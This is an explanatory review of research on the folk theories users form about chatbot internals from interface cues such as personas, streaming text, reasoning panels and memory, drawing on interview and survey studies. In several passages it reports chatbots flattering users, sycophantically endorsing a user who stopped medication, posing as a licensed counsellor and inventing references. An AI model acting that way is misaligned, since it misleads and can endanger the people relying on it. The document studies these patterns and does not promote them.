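# Folk theories users build about AI internals from product interfaces

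## What a chatbot shows its users and what runs behind it

A folk theory is an informal, partly unspoken explanation of how a system works, which people use to make sense of the system and decide what to do with it. Users of AI chatbots build such theories from interface cues, meaning anything the product displays that a user can take as evidence about what is inside. Examples include a named character that writes "I", an answer that arrives a few words at a time, and a panel that looks like a record of thinking. A chatbot is a product that a company builds around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers have trained to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of what users theorise about comes from the product rather than the network.

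Many people who worry about AI, or dismiss that worry, also use chatbots. If they base their understanding of how AI works on the interface, and the interface is misleading, they may misjudge the danger.

### Folk theories and mental models

Researchers have not settled on one definition of a folk theory. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, counted four in their own field, human-computer interaction: one from anthropology, one from cognitive science and two from recent studies of social media. All four describe folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on whether a folk theory must be causal and whether it must be intuitive. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" as a neutral term that refers to the manner of explaining, not to who is explaining, so an engineer can hold a folk theory alongside a good technical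 account.

A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues compare a mental model to a functional blueprint. They describe folk theories as less mechanistic and more expansive, closer to guiding beliefs about the whole system.

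In practice, folk theories and mental models differ more in how researchers study them. Researchers who collect folk theories want to know what a theory means to its holder, including what she fears, whom she blames, and whether she thinks the company is working against her. Whether the theory is true is secondary, if they consider it at all. Researchers who measure mental models test people's understanding and score their answers for accuracy.

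In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,250 people could predict how 25 algorithms would rank posts in a social media feed. Each participant saw political posts in the order one algorithm had ranked them, without being told how it worked, and then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. People guessed best when the algorithm followed an idea they already had, when that idea was a single coherent concept, and when the algorithm applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions was missing, they did little better than chance. Participants could predict some algorithms that ran on an LLM but failed on some that only counted terms, so complexity was not the obstacle.

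A person can predict a chatbot's behavior well while knowing nothing about how it works inside, so accurate predictions are no evidence that the person is right about whether it remembers, wants things or lies. People often rely on such beliefs when they judge risk.

Asking people how well they understand something is not enough either. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, then write step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures. A neighbouring field, explainable AI (XAI), studies methods for explaining an AI system's outputs to people and how those explanations affect them. A continuing concern in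 the field is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

### The thermostat and the news feed

A wrong theory can still guide action tolerably well. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating, starting with 30 households in an exploratory round and then 12 people in more focused sessions. Two theories emerged from the interviews. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace put out heat faster. Engineers agree with the feedback theory. The furnace runs at one rate, so turning the dial far up does not bring the room to the desired temperature any sooner.

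Two of the 12 gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. Drawing also on a Welsh study of 38 houses and a survey of 43 American students, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory. The estimate is rough because the samples were small.

Valve theorists mostly manage their heating well enough. They expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, and it does, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One informant's husband, reasoning from the correct theory, had wrongly concluded that turning the heat down saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again. But the valve theory also encourages people to adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste fuel when they forget to turn it back.

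The study is weakest where it links belief to behaviour. Kempton had hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey, and in one house somebody changed the setting almost every waking hour, as someone who held the valve theory might. But Kempton had no interviews with those families, and concedes that a household quarrelling over the temperature could produce the same record.

Two smaller observations matter more for chatbots. An interviewee named Bill worked out part of the feedback theory under questioning, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Kempton also mentions other data in which people chose the feedback theory on their own once they could see the system operate. A device's display can apparently change how people think it works even when a conversation has no lasting effect.

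Research on social media took up the idea about three decades later. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. These users thought they missed posts because they had scrolled too fast or because a friend had decided to leave them out, when the algorithm had made the choice. A second paper, the subject of Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*, collected ten folk theories of the feed from 40 users and referred back to Kempton's work on thermostats.

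French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and for Twitter in a first study of 3,375 people. Bucher (2016) used tweets and interviews with 25 users to examine how Facebook's algorithm made people feel and what they did as a result. DeVito and colleagues found in 28 interviews about feeds that people combine what they notice on a platform with what they learn elsewhere. They also cite work in cognitive science which found that people rely more on the thing in front of them for clues when it has a visible top layer over hidden ones.

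A chatbot fits that description, but unlike Facebook's feed, it will generate a fluent first-person explanation of how it works whenever a user asks for one.

### One question, followed through the product

In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman distinguished the designer's model of a system from the user's and placed between them the System Image, which is everything the user can encounter, from knobs and displays to manuals and error messages. Users build their model from that image because they have no access to the design. Lin's working model of a chatbot covers the machinery behind the image. Suppose a user types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?"

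Before the model receives a question, the product adds text to it. The product starts with standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, in which the company sets rules and tone. It may then add stored memory, such as a note from an earlier chat that the user has kidney trouble, and passages it has just retrieved from web pages. These additions, the question and the conversation so far make up the context, which is the text the model works from. The user sees the question she typed and perhaps, later, some links. She doesn't see the instructions, and often doesn't see the notes or passages either. If the answer mentions her kidneys, she may well conclude that the chatbot remembers her. In a sense it does, but only because the product pasted a note from a database into the context.

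The model then returns a probability for every token that could come next, a rule called the decoding policy picks one, the product adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. Say that three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One common setting, the temperature, changes these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the product raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the answers grow more predictable. The user sees one answer and none of the other candidates, and a second attempt might come out differently.

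Many products stream text, showing it on the screen as the model generates it, which looks much like typing. Training and standing instructions together produce a persona, the name, voice and character that a product presents. Lin traces the familiar "assistant voice" to choices such as low temperature and long, cautious system prompts, none of which are intrinsic to the model. Still, a name and the use of "I" encourage mind perception, which means attributing thought, intention, feeling or consciousness to something.

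Many current models generate text called a reasoning trace before the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the model produces this trace in the same way as everything else it writes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, one marker opens the reasoning and another opens the answer, and separate software sends the two to different places. The reasoning panel on the screen shows the trace or, in most leading products, a summary of it.

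Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold their models' actual reasoning traces and show users what appear to be summaries. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a 2025 page for developers, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Developers pay for the full trace, so the billed token count does not match the number of tokens displayed.

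The reasoning text in a chatbot's panel has also changed between model versions, though the panel itself can look the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's current documentation tells developers that the visible text is never the raw trace, and that many models return no such text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI withheld raw traces starting with its first reasoning model, o1. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted as a wish to stop rivals from training on the traces.

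Timing is also an unreliable cue. Anthropic's migration notes, quoted in Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, warn that summarised thinking may arrive in uneven bursts with delays in between. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers who want text to appear sooner to have the model generate a short preamble before the deeper reasoning. So a pause in the panel may have nothing to do with a hard step in the problem, and an opening line may come before the reasoning it seems to report. Even the raw trace would not show users how faithful it is. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or explanation reports what actually produced the answer, and Palod and colleagues cite evidence that traces are not fully faithful.

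Filters can act on the question before it reaches the model or on the answer before it reaches the user. Lin's example is the official app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, where programs on the company's servers monitor both and interrupt or overwrite text about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who watches a paragraph vanish has good evidence of a filter. But training also put part of the censorship into the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so she would be wrong to infer that the model behind the filter is uncensored. Independent groups that wanted to remove the censorship had to retrain or edit the model. With closed models, outsiders cannot tell how much of a refusal comes from a filter and how much from the weights.

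### Four distinctions and six misconceptions

Lin uses four distinctions to locate the common errors, including one between training and the deployed system. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. They then train the same weights on example answers and human preferences, and the finished product adds tools and retrieval. GeneGPT, an LLM with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who judges what the product can do from the idea that "it only predicts the next word" will miss this difference in performance.

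Another distinction is between the distribution of possible answers and the one sample on the screen. The third is between kinds of memory: what training left in the weights, what the current context contains, and what the product stores outside the model. The last is between competence at tasks and agency, which means having beliefs and aims. Each of Lin's six misconceptions is partly right but fails to make at least one of these distinctions.

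| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Pretraining teaches prediction of the next token | Further training and tools change what the system can do |
| Their output is the average of the internet | They learn the patterns of a vast body of text | Rare answers are in the distribution too; blandness usually reflects product choices |
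| They only repeat memorised text | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed during use, and the context has a limit | Products may store notes and feed them back in |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist | Training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
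| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They handle many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task does not establish beliefs or desires, and lacking a body does not make the skill trivial |

Some of these distinctions, namely those about training, sampling and memory, are matters of engineering. A researcher with access to the product can check whether a user's beliefs about them are right, but this takes care. For example, "It learns from my chats" is wrong if it means that the model's weights change during the conversation, but the company may keep the logs and train a later model on them.

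User beliefs about a chatbot's competence and agency are harder to judge. Lin states flatly that LLMs lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and consciousness, but also grants that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or possess agency. These two statements are hard to reconcile. Researchers therefore cannot use Lin's framework to justify scoring "it understands me" as a plain mistake.

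### From cue to theory to risk

The concern about chatbot interfaces is that an interface cue can lead users to form a folk theory, which then affects how they judge the risks of AI. For example, a user who watches a panel fill with first-person deliberation might conclude that she is reading the system's private thoughts, and become more frightened of AI, or more trusting of it, as a result.

Evidence for one part of the chain from interface cue to folk theory to perceived risk does not establish the other parts. Interviews can show that people hold a theory, but they can hardly show where it came from, since the same people read the news and watch films. To show that a cue produces a theory, an experimenter has to change only that cue. If people who see a mind in the chatbot also fear AI more, the theory may have caused the fear, or people who were already afraid may be quicker to see a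 mind.

Distortion here means a change in someone's judgment of AI risk caused by a false belief about how the system works. Many false beliefs don't change that judgment, much as Bill's valve theory didn't stop him from keeping his house warm enough. Alarm that comes from learning something true about the system is not distortion, however strong it is.

A folk theory can exaggerate a system or belittle it. A theory that belittles it, such as "just autocomplete", is called deflationary. Lin argues that seeing chatbots as mere parrots leads people to understate the risks of unreliability, scale and misuse, while seeing them as near-persons pulls the debate toward premature questions about rights. But exaggerating a system does not always lead to exaggerated fear of it. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a human-like mind may fear that it is scheming, or may trust it to be kind. Someone who thinks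 it is autocomplete may dismiss talk of dangerous agents and still not want it used in a hospital.

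## What people say in interviews about answers, memory and lies

Researchers mostly use interviews and focus groups to find out which folk theories exist. They have to do this before they can count how many people hold each one. The samples are small, usually between a dozen and three dozen people.

### Terms, trial and analogy

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how generative AI chatbots work. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", reasoning back from what a chatbot did when they used it, and comparing it to familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. They also shaped people's strategies for using chatbots.

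Any of these methods can mislead people. The term "machine learning" can wrongly suggest that the model learns during a conversation from whoever is talking to it. One interviewee in India used an analogy, calling AI chatbots "nothing but a library". A library holds documents that people wrote, so the analogy implies that a wrong answer comes from a bad document. But a model can also generate a falsehood that appears in none of its sources.

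The library remark comes from *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology. CNTI asked weekly chatbot users in India and the United States to share their screens and think aloud. Many of them talked about what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". CNTI counts this as inaccurate because, it says, chatbots work from patterns and not by reasoning. That claim about the models is contestable, so it is a poor basis for marking users wrong.

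CNTI's finding about links is firmer. Interviewees tended to assume that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they took the links as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Anyone can test the users' belief by comparing an answer with its source.

Trying out a chatbot can mislead people about how it works, because it also generates claims about itself. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, catalogued mistakes programmers might make, drawing on published studies and a workshop of about 45 software engineering researchers. In one anecdote, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask for an update. In another, a developer asked a model why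 it had suggested some code and was confident that the answer would describe its actual reasoning. The paper calls this belief "native explainability". A reasoning panel seems likely to encourage it.

O'Brien and colleagues then read 500 conversations about Python code from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a free chatbot. The chatbot could not search the web, run code or accept files, but judging by their prompts, some users seemed to assume that it could. The researchers had only the logs and could not interview the users, and they call the mistakes only "potential" misconceptions. A user who pastes in a web address may just be testing whether the chatbot can open it. An earlier study they cite had better evidence, because programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches when their own logs showed that web search was off.

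A false belief about a product can become true when the product changes. OpenAI released a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later made it a default feature. A subscriber who had wrongly believed that ChatGPT ran its code would then have been right, even without knowing about the change.

### Where the data goes

Drawing a system forces people to commit to a view of its parts. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 adults in the United States try to book a New York hotel with Gemini and with ChatGPT, using scripted prompts and made-up personal details. Gemini searched through Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT through the travel company Expedia. Participants stopped just before submitting the booking, then drew a diagram of where their information had gone and explained it to the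 interviewer.

The drawings of Gemini showed four mental models:

- Four people held the "Key Player" model, in which the chatbot actively collects the user's details and passes them to Google to complete the booking.
- Four held the "Medium" model, in which the chatbot is only a window onto Google, and Google does the work.
- Four held the "Representation" model, in which Gemini and Google are one and the same.
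- Nine held the "Agent" model, in which the chatbot deals directly with the hotel service and the parent company plays no part.

For ChatGPT, all 21 held the Agent model, so OpenAI had no place in anybody's account of the data flow.

Wang and colleagues connect this omission to trust. Participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and had fewer concerns about it, even though it involved two companies instead of one. One man would not give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy, but someone who doesn't picture OpenAI as part of the arrangement wouldn't worry about its record.

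Twelve of the 21 people gave different accounts of two products that did the same job. This suggests that something about the products shaped their theories, in addition to what they already believed about AI. But the products differed in name, parent company's reputation and booking partner, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered. The task was also partly staged. ChatGPT could not complete a hotel booking at the time, even with the Expedia plug-in, and when a booking failed, the researchers showed participants a screenshot of a successful one in Gemini.

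### What the chatbot remembers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Chinese about LLM memory, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) here means feeding notes from earlier conversations back into the model's context.

A substantial group of participants thought that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. This is wrong about the memory feature, but it fairly describes the context, and any chatbot that keeps no notes. It also gives users a workable trick, opening a new chat when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. Like Kempton's valve theory of the thermostat, the belief is useful but sometimes fails, such as when the product carries a note into the new chat.

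Other participants thought their conversations became part of the model's training data. One asked whether memory meant "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" and training the model on it, and worried about where the data would end up. The memory feature does not train the model, but the worry has some basis, since companies may train later models on their chat logs.

Participants with some technical background often described a more active process. One pictured the chatbot picking out the points worth keeping and storing them in a separate "memory", which is close to what the product does. Many people, whatever their background, said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

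These beliefs contradict one another less than they seem to, because they correspond roughly to the kinds of memory that Lin distinguishes, which are the context, the weights and the notes stored outside the model. Most participants had noticed something real but attributed it to the wrong part of the system. People who think a new chat wipes everything may disclose too much, while those who think the model absorbs every conversation may fear that it will repeat their secrets to strangers.

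A person can think of a chatbot's memory in both mechanical and personal terms. One participant described memory as "the stacking of text content", added to the question each time, but also hoped that a chatbot with memory "would be like someone who knows you".

### Four explanations of one wrong answer

Users' beliefs about data and memory are mostly about how the system works. When a chatbot says something false, users also have to decide whether anyone intended to deceive them.

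In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues define humanlike deception as an agent's intentional attempt to make someone believe what the agent thinks is false, in pursuit of a further goal. Ordinary lies fit this definition. In "banal" deception, a term they take from the media scholar Simone Natale, the machine needs no motive, and a person comes to believe something false because the setting encourages mental shortcuts, for instance through fluent, humanlike text. Zhan and colleagues assume from the start that LLMs are capable only of banal deception, so their study cannot count as evidence for that assumption.

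In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI hallucinations, treats the case as a confident falsehood from a system that doesn't understand accuracy or intend to deceive.

Flattery is exaggerated praise. It is closely related to sycophantic agreement, in which the chatbot endorses whatever the user believes, true or not. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that training on human feedback can produce flattery as a by-product, because it rewards answers that seem helpful. They call this unplanned manipulation inadvertent. Manipulation is by design when a company deliberately tunes its chatbot for engagement, persuasion or profit. The categories overlap, since flattery is defined by what the answer says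 and a company could also plan it.

Suppose the user who asked about ibuprofen and her blood-pressure tablets has kidney trouble. The chatbot cheerfully answers yes, and her pharmacist later tells her this was bad advice. She would explain the chatbot's answer differently under each theory.

| Theory | What she thinks happened | Whom she blames | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The chatbot had the right answer and gave her a false one for a purpose of its own | The chatbot | Signs that the model represented the right answer and had a goal that the false one served |
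| Error | The model generated a plausible sentence that happened to be wrong | The developers, herself for asking badly, or nobody | Answers that vary between attempts, and mistakes that benefit no one |
| Flattery | The chatbot gave her the answer she seemed to want | The chatbot, or the people who trained it | An answer that changes when she hints that she hopes for a no |
| Manipulation by design | The company tuned the chatbot to please her or to sell her something | The company | Internal records, or mistakes that keep favouring the company |

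She can't tell from the answer which row she is in. If she complains and the chatbot apologises, she will take the apology as a confession if she thinks it lied, or as a formality if she thinks it made a mistake. She can test for flattery by asking again as if she hoped for the opposite answer. She has no comparable test for lying, and experts disagree about whether current models have intentions that could make a falsehood a lie.

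### Incompetent, autonomous or hostile

In early 2024, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Britain and the United States who had reported receiving "deceptive" answers from ChatGPT. The interviews covered who should be responsible for those answers. Nine of the 12 said that ChatGPT isn't conscious and so doesn't deceive on purpose. "It hasn't lied to me," one of them said. "I take it as incompetence." The study's framing leaned toward deceit, so their denials are more convincing than they would have been in reply to a neutral question. But the denials may also reflect reluctance, since few people want to tell a researcher that they think their computer is lying to them.

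Six of the 12 offered a reason for the false answers, and the rest found them strange but had no explanation. Three thought that ChatGPT tries to sound coherent whatever the facts are. Another thought that it misreads words in the prompt, and another that its training data might be wrong, like the bad document in the library. Many engineers would also say roughly that ChatGPT "tries" to sound right, but this still gives the system an aim. People separate error from intention less cleanly in conversation than the definitions do.

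Eight interviewees held the developers responsible, five the company that runs the product and four the users, with some naming more than one. Only one blamed ChatGPT alone, reasoning that he dealt directly with it and gave no thought to anyone else who might be involved. The participants who drew ChatGPT's data flow also left out OpenAI, but this made them more trusting.

People reacted much more strongly to outright nonsense. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 participants after they had used ChatGPT 3.5 and received meaningless and unpredictable responses. People who had a computer science background or already used LLMs regularly interpreted the nonsense as an error. Novices saw it as something the model did of its own accord.

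The nonsense also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT. It had seemed soothing and polite, but afterwards it seemed either an obscure "alien" or something humanlike and potentially hostile to humankind. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, interpret this reaction as depending on whether a person's mental model can account for the response. In their view, experienced users treat it as a malfunction and carry on, while novices can't explain it and come to fear AI in general.

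Of the interview studies here, this one comes closest to showing how something on the screen leads to a theory and then to fear. But Rapp and colleagues also suggest that the unsettling feelings the nonsense provoked may reveal a fear of AI that participants already had. If so, the theory of an autonomous machine may have come from films and news stories. Twenty interviews cannot establish which explanation is right. They also cannot show that experience reduced fear, since people who study computing or use LLMs often may have been less afraid of AI to begin with.

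Students who wrote about hallucinations were calmer than Rapp's novices. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analyzed 152 comments from 58 students who gave usable accounts of hallucinations they had encountered. Of these comments, 91% described the problem itself or the subject in which it came up, and 4% blamed the prompt, for example for being too long or too vague. A handful expressed feelings, including one from a student who found it "disappointing and quite creepy". The students may have been calmer because they were recalling past mistakes, not watching a chatbot break down in front of them. The word "hallucination" may also have mattered, since it already labels the answer a malfunction.

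People can also treat a chatbot's mistake as a social slip, something between a fault and a lie. CNTI found that its interviewees forgave chatbots for wrong answers and gently chided them into correcting themselves, but did not show the same patience with news articles. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates and found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of heavier use the following week. They conclude that students find it rewarding when the system acknowledges a failure and repairs it. It may instead be that apologies mostly follow complaints, and that the students who complain are the ones who intend to keep using ChatGPT. One cannot tell from the message logs whether any of the students thought ChatGPT was sorry.

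### When flattery looks like good manners

Shi and colleagues showed 11 scenarios to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Each scenario contained two answers to the same request, one with a manipulative feature and one without. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation, and participants did not know that one answer in each pair was manipulative. They first said whether either answer felt manipulative or deceptive, and later said which they preferred and who was to blame.

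Whether participants noticed manipulation depended heavily on its type. When a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about bedroom lighting, 31 of the 34 objected. Only 17 objected when it lavished praise on a user who wanted an IQ estimate. The others often took the praise for the ordinary politeness they expected from an assistant. One woman said she would assume the AI was right and that she was in the top 1–2%.

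In another scenario the chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication. One participant found the reply "heart-warming", but after reading the more careful alternative she felt "deceived by the first answer". The comparison had changed her theory of the first reply. Some participants noticed the flattery and liked it anyway, and one described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

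Blame also varied with the scenario. When the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When it produced academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Perhaps participants assumed that somebody must have approved the fake licence but that the model had made up the references by itself.

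Shi and colleagues conclude that participants who blamed the model spoke as if it had agency or inherent tendencies, which are different things. One such participant said that "the model itself might have bias", and another that it was in the LLM's nature to respond to input. Neither remark attributes an intention to the model. Other comments come closer to doing so. One participant accused the chatbot of "making things up to look authoritative", which describes both an error and a motive. Another said that it was "echoing your view so you stay engaged", which could be the model's aim or the company's. People who blamed the company were sometimes more explicit about intention, like the participant who thought the company had made the model do this intentionally.

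So counting whom people blame is a poor way to measure how many believe that chatbots have intentions. An interviewer would also have to ask whether the model wanted anything, and that question has its own problems.

### What the interviewer adds

People will usually give an explanation if asked, though it may not last, as Kempton found with Bill and his thermostat. A chatbot user who has never wondered whether ChatGPT has motives may form a view seconds after an interviewer raises the subject, and in the transcript that view looks the same as a long-held conviction.

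Some interview questions suggest most of the theory to the participant. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), interviewers asked participants who had tried several versions of a chatbot, "Did you find yourself attributing human-like qualities to the language model?" and then asked for examples. Someone who hadn't done so would search her memory for a moment that might qualify. The interview opened with a more neutral question, whether anything about the responses had been surprising. If a participant mentioned humanlike qualities in reply to that question, it would be much better evidence, because the question didn't suggest them.

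The interviewer's influence is partly visible in the study of manipulative answers. When a participant saw nothing manipulative in a scenario, the moderator defined the pattern before continuing the discussion. Only 17 people noticed the flattery, but Shi and colleagues use a total of 25 when they report how many of those who recognised it still preferred the flattering answer. For the product recommendations, which almost everyone spotted, both figures are 31. The eight extra people may have seen the flattery as manipulation only after the moderator defined it. One participant more or less said so: "I wouldn't have realized [it was manipulation] if it wasn't pointed out".

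Vocabulary can have the same effect before an interview begins. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who reported "deceptive" responses. The survey from which they drew their interviewees counted oversimplified and outdated answers as deceptive, and these were the two most common complaints. Most people would probably call such answers unhelpful or stale and not think of deceit unless a questionnaire suggested it.

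These studies include almost no one who avoids chatbots altogether. CNTI recruited people who use chatbots every week and follow the news. Shi's participants had all used an LLM at least five times in the past month, and many studied computing or design. Zhang's were in their late teens and twenties, and most had university degrees. Some people who avoid chatbots may do so because they are afraid of AI, so their absence is a serious gap for anyone studying whether folk theories cause alarm.

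Small samples also make proportions unreliable. One of Zhan's 12 interviewees held ChatGPT itself responsible for its deceptive answers, compared with 21% of the 220 survey respondents from whom the interviewees were drawn. Interviews can show that a theory exists and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is. Much of this material is also older than the reasoning panel. Rapp's participants used ChatGPT 3.5, and Zhan's interviews took place months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

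Even a careful interview records only what a person thinks at the time. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* and found that users alternate between treating an LLM as a tool and as something humanlike, depending on which risk they want to manage. A researcher who sorts each person into a single category will miss these shifts.

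What people say may also differ from what they do. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of knowledge work, found that the stance people described toward a chatbot often did not match how they interacted with it. Someone can sincerely call a chatbot a mere tool and still treat it as a colleague. Researchers therefore need both interviews and logs of behaviour from the same person. CNTI's method of watching people's screens while they talk partly meets this need.

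## How common these beliefs are in surveys

The interviewee in India who called chatbots "nothing but a library" has plenty of company. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They chose among four answers:

- 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database.
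- 28% said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned.
- 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said a human in the background writes each answer.

The breakdown comes from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the institute's public dataset. The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population and report a margin of error of 3.2 points. Regular chatbot users did no better than anyone else, with 44% choosing the database answer and 27% the next-word answer.

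Two thirds of respondents chose an explanation in which the chatbot plays back text that already exists. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database has little reason to worry that it has aims of its own or might scheme. Answers about training fit the same picture. Only 39% said that AI learned to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% said that programmers wrote rules for it and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

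### Trusting the database

The blog post argues that people who think chatbots retrieve answers from a database will trust them too much, because they assume the answers are verified facts. Another survey makes this less certain. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 US adults online in October 2025 how far they agreed with a series of statements. The table groups all levels of agreement together, and does the same for disagreement.

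| Statement about AI or generative AI | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer might still be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| It may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, it will always tell the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| It only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| If connected to the internet, it will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |
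| It can only do what humans tell it to do | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| It can distinguish what is true and false | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| It should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions | 65% | 24% | 11% |

If both surveys are right about the American public, at least 19% of adults believe in the database and also expect errors, because the 45% who chose the database and the 74% who said a definitive answer might be wrong add up to 119%. The two beliefs are compatible, since a database can contain mistakes, but people who hold both might expect the company to fix a wrong answer by correcting the entry behind it.

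The Searchlight survey appears to show less awareness of errors because its question tested vocabulary. Only 51% knew what "hallucination" means when people say it about AI. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. The blog post concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but people can understand the problem without knowing the term. Among the respondents of Eom and colleagues, 74% knew that a confident answer could be wrong, but only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating".

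### How much the questions put into people's heads

Searchlight's four figures add up to 100%, so the question apparently offered no "don't know" option. About 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot but still had to say how one works. When Eom and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, between a fifth and just over a third of people chose it for the statements about false answers. If a similar share of Searchlight's respondents had no view, some of the 45% picked the option that sounded most familiar. But regular users chose the database at least as often as other people, which suggests that uninformed guessing isn't the whole explanation.

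The 6% who chose a hidden human writer are hard to tell apart from careless respondents. On the survey's easiest question, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but 5% said chatbots mainly play video games, 5% that they control robots and 4% that they manage spreadsheets. Since such unlikely answers drew 4% or 5% each, 6% is weak evidence that anyone believes in a hidden human writer.

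The answer that Searchlight scored as correct is also incomplete. "Guessing what words should come next" describes how the model generates text, but by August 2025 the leading chatbots could also search the web and use other tools. A user who has watched ChatGPT search and list links has some reason to say that it looks things up. She is still wrong about the "exact answer", because the model writes its reply from the pages it finds and can misreport them. Seeing these searches may help explain why regular users did no better. A fairer set of options would have included one in which the chatbot finds documents and then writes an answer from them.

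Choosing the correct option doesn't prove understanding either. Someone who thinks chatbots are "just autocomplete", one of Lin's six misconceptions, would also choose it. The 28% probably includes both people who understand how a model generates text and people who merely have a low opinion of chatbots.

Agree-or-disagree statements avoid some of these difficulties but add others. The 42% who agreed with "Can only do what humans tell them to do" could have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt, which is roughly true, or that somebody specified each thing it will write, which is false. Eom and colleagues also told respondents that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision" before asking whether generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. 22% agreed, and the earlier description may have raised that figure by suggesting the idea.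 They also separately described generative AI as "a tool", which may have had the opposite effect.

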